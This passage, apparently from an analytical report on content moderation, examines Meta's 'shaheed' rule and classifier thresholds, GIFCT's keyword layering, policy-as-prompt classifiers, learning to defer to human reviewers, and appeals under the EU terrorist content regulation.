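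SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, welcomed the end of the blanket ban but called Meta's response to the Board vague. It complained that Meta still kept its list of designated groups and its banned terms secret, and that Meta had ignored the Board's questions about the thresholds for automatic removal. Meta had replied that its website already explained how its classifiers work, but it gave no thresholds. Without the thresholds or error rates for Arabic, neither SMEX nor CyberWell can show which error is more common under the new rule.

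### Lower and higher thresholds

The "shaheed" rule changed how much one word counts. A platform can also move the threshold, which affects every post that the software scores.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid comments when its software rated them at least 80% likely to be hostile. After the Hamas attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. By the formula used earlier for Twitter's trade-off, a platform that acts above a threshold of t treats a wrongful action as t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed violation. This ratio is 4 at 80% and one third at 25%, so a wrongly hidden comment, relative to a missed hostile one, counted for a twelfth as much in the Palestinian territories as it normally did.

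If the software's scores were accurate, about three quarters of the comments that scored just above 25% were harmless. A lower threshold might still have been reasonable if the software systematically scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. But the audit of Meta's conduct in 2021 had concluded that its Arabic classifier was probably less accurate in that dialect, so harmless comments may have scored too high. Meta has published no count of either error for this change.

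Meta also lowered its threshold for removing posts automatically. Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* reports that two Oversight Board decisions in December 2023 revealed the change, which applied to policies on hate speech, violence, incitement and harassment. The Board found that Meta had removed posts that users should have been able to share. One showed the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza, and the other showed an Israeli woman pleading with her kidnappers. The lower threshold therefore led to the removal of legitimate posts about the war from both sides, though two cases can't show how often this happened.

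In January 2025 Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence from its systems before removing a post, and that it would act on less serious violations only after users reported them. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had roughly halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and violent or graphic content became slightly more common on Facebook.

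Unusually, Meta published something about both kinds of error, but the figures show little about extremism because they cover all policies together and other things, including some of the rules, changed at the same time. Meta also said it would continue to use automated systems against terrorism, which it counts among the most serious violations. A journalist whose report resembles support for Hamas may therefore have gained much less from the change than someone who writes rude comments.

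Both changes are blunter than the regional weights that DMET proposed, which would adjust only one indicator. Lowering the threshold for a whole territory departs furthest from DMET's aim, because it makes every indicator more likely to trigger action there, including those that local people use innocently. The public learnt of the Palestinian threshold from a newspaper, whereas DMET's designers hoped that platforms would explain their exemptions.

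### Requiring several signals

Under the new "shaheed" rule, one weak signal is no longer enough for removal, an approach researchers call layering. Suppose each of three word lists matches 5% of harmless posts and 60% of extremist ones. If the matches are independent, a system that requires all three will flag 0.0125% of harmless posts and 21.6% of extremist ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 12 for one list to 1,728 for all three, but the system misses nearly four fifths of extremist posts.

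In 2022, GIFCT used keyword lists to look for signs of a terrorist attack soon after it began. The lists covered white supremacist and Islamist extremist language, mass violence and immediacy ("breaking", "now"). GIFCT collected 82,440 posts and articles from sources including Twitter, Instagram, Telegram, news sites, blogs and the dark web.

Single lists performed badly. "AWD" brought up all-wheel-drive cars as well as Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group. The name of National Action, a banned neo-Nazi group, also matched National Action Network, the US civil rights organisation that Al Sharpton founded. Many of the Islamist terms were common in mainstream Arabic discussion, which made them poor indicators of extremism.

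GIFCT then required each item to contain at least one extremist keyword, one mass violence keyword and one immediacy keyword. This reduced the collection to 1,078 items, of which 511 were news items with a white supremacist keyword. About 18% of these concerned a white supremacist incident or threat, and were mostly reports of arrests and trials. The rest included a car review that described a vehicle "bombing" along a freeway, sports reports, and articles on police brutality and counter-terrorism policy. Only 7% of the 265 items from other websites and apps were relevant.

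The multiplication in the worked example is valid only if matches on the three lists are independent, but journalists writing about terrorism use words from all three together. Adding more lists like these therefore separates news reports from extremist posts less well than calculated.

GIFCT also estimated what it had missed. Of the ten attacks related to Islamist groups that it had alerted companies to during the collection period, only four appeared in the data. The researchers concluded that layering had reduced false positives somewhat but had not improved recall. They reported no precision figure for the single lists, so the size of that reduction is unknown. The trial was not designed to classify political speech, and GIFCT did not measure how often its lists would match posts by ordinary party supporters.

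### Classifiers that follow a written policy

With policy-as-prompt, a platform could replace the old "shaheed" rule by editing a paragraph of the prompt. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for policy-as-prompt classification, in October 2025.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. The larger version succeeded on fewer than half of the inputs, slightly better than GPT-5, a much larger general model. This strict measure combines wrongful flags with missed violations and doesn't show how the model handles extremism in particular. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model that only reads the policy.

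*Beyond the pale* came closer to a trial on extremist text by comparing definitions. It showed that changing the wording of a definition can greatly alter how much a model flags, but the specialist's samples were too small to show which wording gave the better balance of errors.

CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission to the Oversight Board, welcomes the potential of language models but warns that they may miss coded hate, as well as humour and remarks that disguise hate. One of its examples is a video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice-box emoji stands for Jews. A platform could quickly add the emoji to its written policy and would then catch more such posts, but the model might also flag posts about school lunches. To check for this, the platform would have to test the model with the old and new wording on the same labelled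 posts, including plenty of harmless ones that use the emoji, and compare how many hateful posts it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

### Deferring to people whose reliability changes

Platforms often send difficult posts to people, but people's accuracy varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who wrongly flagged about 17% of healthy cases in the early morning and about 28% in the late morning.

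Mou and colleagues designed a system that decides whether software or a person should judge each case. Ideally, it would hand over a case at time t when

P(person is right at time t | case) ≥ P(software's best answer is right | case).

Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that a post is harmless. The system should hand the post to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time at the start of a shift, but use the software's classification if the same reviewer is right only 65% of the time at the end of the shift.

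These probabilities are not available to the system, so it has to learn when to defer. It scores every possible label for each post, as well as the option "defer". Training raises the score of the correct label, and also raises the defer score whenever the expert answered correctly. In use, the system passes the post to the expert if "defer" has the highest score.

Ordinary versions of this method assume that the expert's reliability never changes. Mou and colleagues added a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next, including whether the expert was right the last time the system checked. The system can check only the cases it handed to the expert, and only if somebody later verifies the answer. A simpler version has no memory and learns a separate defer score for each position in the sequence.

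For the hate speech test, the researchers used 24,783 English tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They divided the tweets into sequences of ten and invented three experts. One became steadily less accurate, one improved and then tired, and one improved with practice. The table shows the share of tweets that each combination of software and expert labelled correctly.

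| Simulated expert | Ordinary deferral | Separate score for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Improvement, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
| Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

The recurrent version did best with all three experts. With the declining expert, it made about 80 mistakes per 1,000 tweets instead of 93. Accuracy counts all errors together, so the mistakes avoided could have been wrongful flags, missed hate speech or confusion between hateful and merely offensive tweets. The training method also counts every mistake equally, so a platform that considered wrongful flags worse would have to change it.

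The simulated experts were also easier to work with than real moderators, because their accuracy depended only on their position in the sequence and not on how hard the tweet was to classify. Facebook's reviewers in Casablanca struggled with particular Arabic dialects, a problem that breaks would not have fixed. If the people who verify the answers have the same weakness, the system will learn to trust reviewers on the posts they misjudge.

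The evidence from real people covers only images. In a replay of answers from three people who had labelled pictures of animals and vehicles, the recurrent version beat ordinary deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations with the same pictures, removing all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning a typical pattern of fatigue. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

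The method also assumes that a post's correct label stays the same over time, so it adapts to a tired reviewer but not to context drift. A system that checked answers against old labels might rate a reviewer who noticed the drift early as unreliable and then send them fewer posts.

### Appeals and human review

Appeals can reverse wrongful flags but can't find extremists the software missed. Their effect also depends on how many people get a proper hearing. The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, 33% more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, about one per 8,600 appeals. It can therefore do more by changing a rule, as with "shaheed", than by correcting individual mistakes. The Board has also raised "due process concerns" about how Meta closes accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

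Organisations in Meta's Trusted Partner programme have a faster route. According to the Board's annual report, Meta resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while the programme's volume quadrupled. Yet Meta didn't reply to nearly half of the appeals that 7amleh, a partner, made between 2021 and 2025. Both figures could be accurate, since the programme covers 113 countries and the average can be high even if service in one of them is poor.

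Since the start of 2025, Meta has also let users avoid a first strike by completing an educational exercise. In three months, nearly 3 million people began the exercise, and more than 80% finished it. But Meta excludes the most serious violations, including glorifying dangerous organisations. If the software misclassified a user's news report as glorifying Hamas, the user would therefore not be able to avoid a strike this way.

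The EU regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, requires platforms that use automated tools against such content to have effective safeguards against removing lawful material, in particular human oversight and verification. Platforms must also run a complaints procedure, restore content they removed by mistake and tell the person who complained the outcome within two weeks. But the regulation gives them only one hour to comply with a removal order from a national authority, which leaves little time for careful checking.

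The regulation doesn't specify how accurate the human check must be, though its accuracy greatly affects how many people are wrongly flagged. The hypothetical software described earlier flagged 900 extremist accounts and 9,990 others. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the correct flags and overturn 80% of the wrong ones. That would leave 855 extremists and 1,998 ordinary users flagged. Precision would rise from 8% to 30%, but reviewers would mistakenly clear 45 extremists. If they instead confirmed 77% of the wrong flags, to borrow the disputed figure from Facebook's Arabic documents, precision would be only 10%.

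No published trial appears to have tested the regulation's safeguards by sending a random half of flagged posts to human reviewers and comparing both types of error between the two halves. Platforms' published complaint figures can't replace such a trial, partly because they leave out extremist posts that nobody flagged.

### Changes without a published trial

No trial of DMET's regional weights appears to have been published either. Meta has done something similar on a smaller scale by auditing its slur lists in 22 countries that held elections in 2024. A listed word can count against anyone who uses it, so removing an outdated one is a form of recalibration. The Board's annual report mentions the audit as a way to improve accuracy, but gives neither the error rates before and after nor the number of words changed.

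Lists of groups also go out of date. In 2022 Meta used its process for removing names from its list of dangerous organisations and individuals fewer than ten times. Under the criteria it published in January 2024, Meta can remove a group only if the group is no longer involved in violence or hate, isn't a symbol of either, and isn't on the US government's lists of terrorists and major drug traffickers. A movement that disarmed years ago could therefore stay on Meta's list for as long as it remained on a US one, and posts supporting it would still count as violations.

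On the Board's advice, Meta agreed to audit the whole list regularly. It declined to publish how many names each tier contains or how many it adds and removes, because it thought people might misinterpret the numbers without the full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the audits remove groups that no longer belong on the list.
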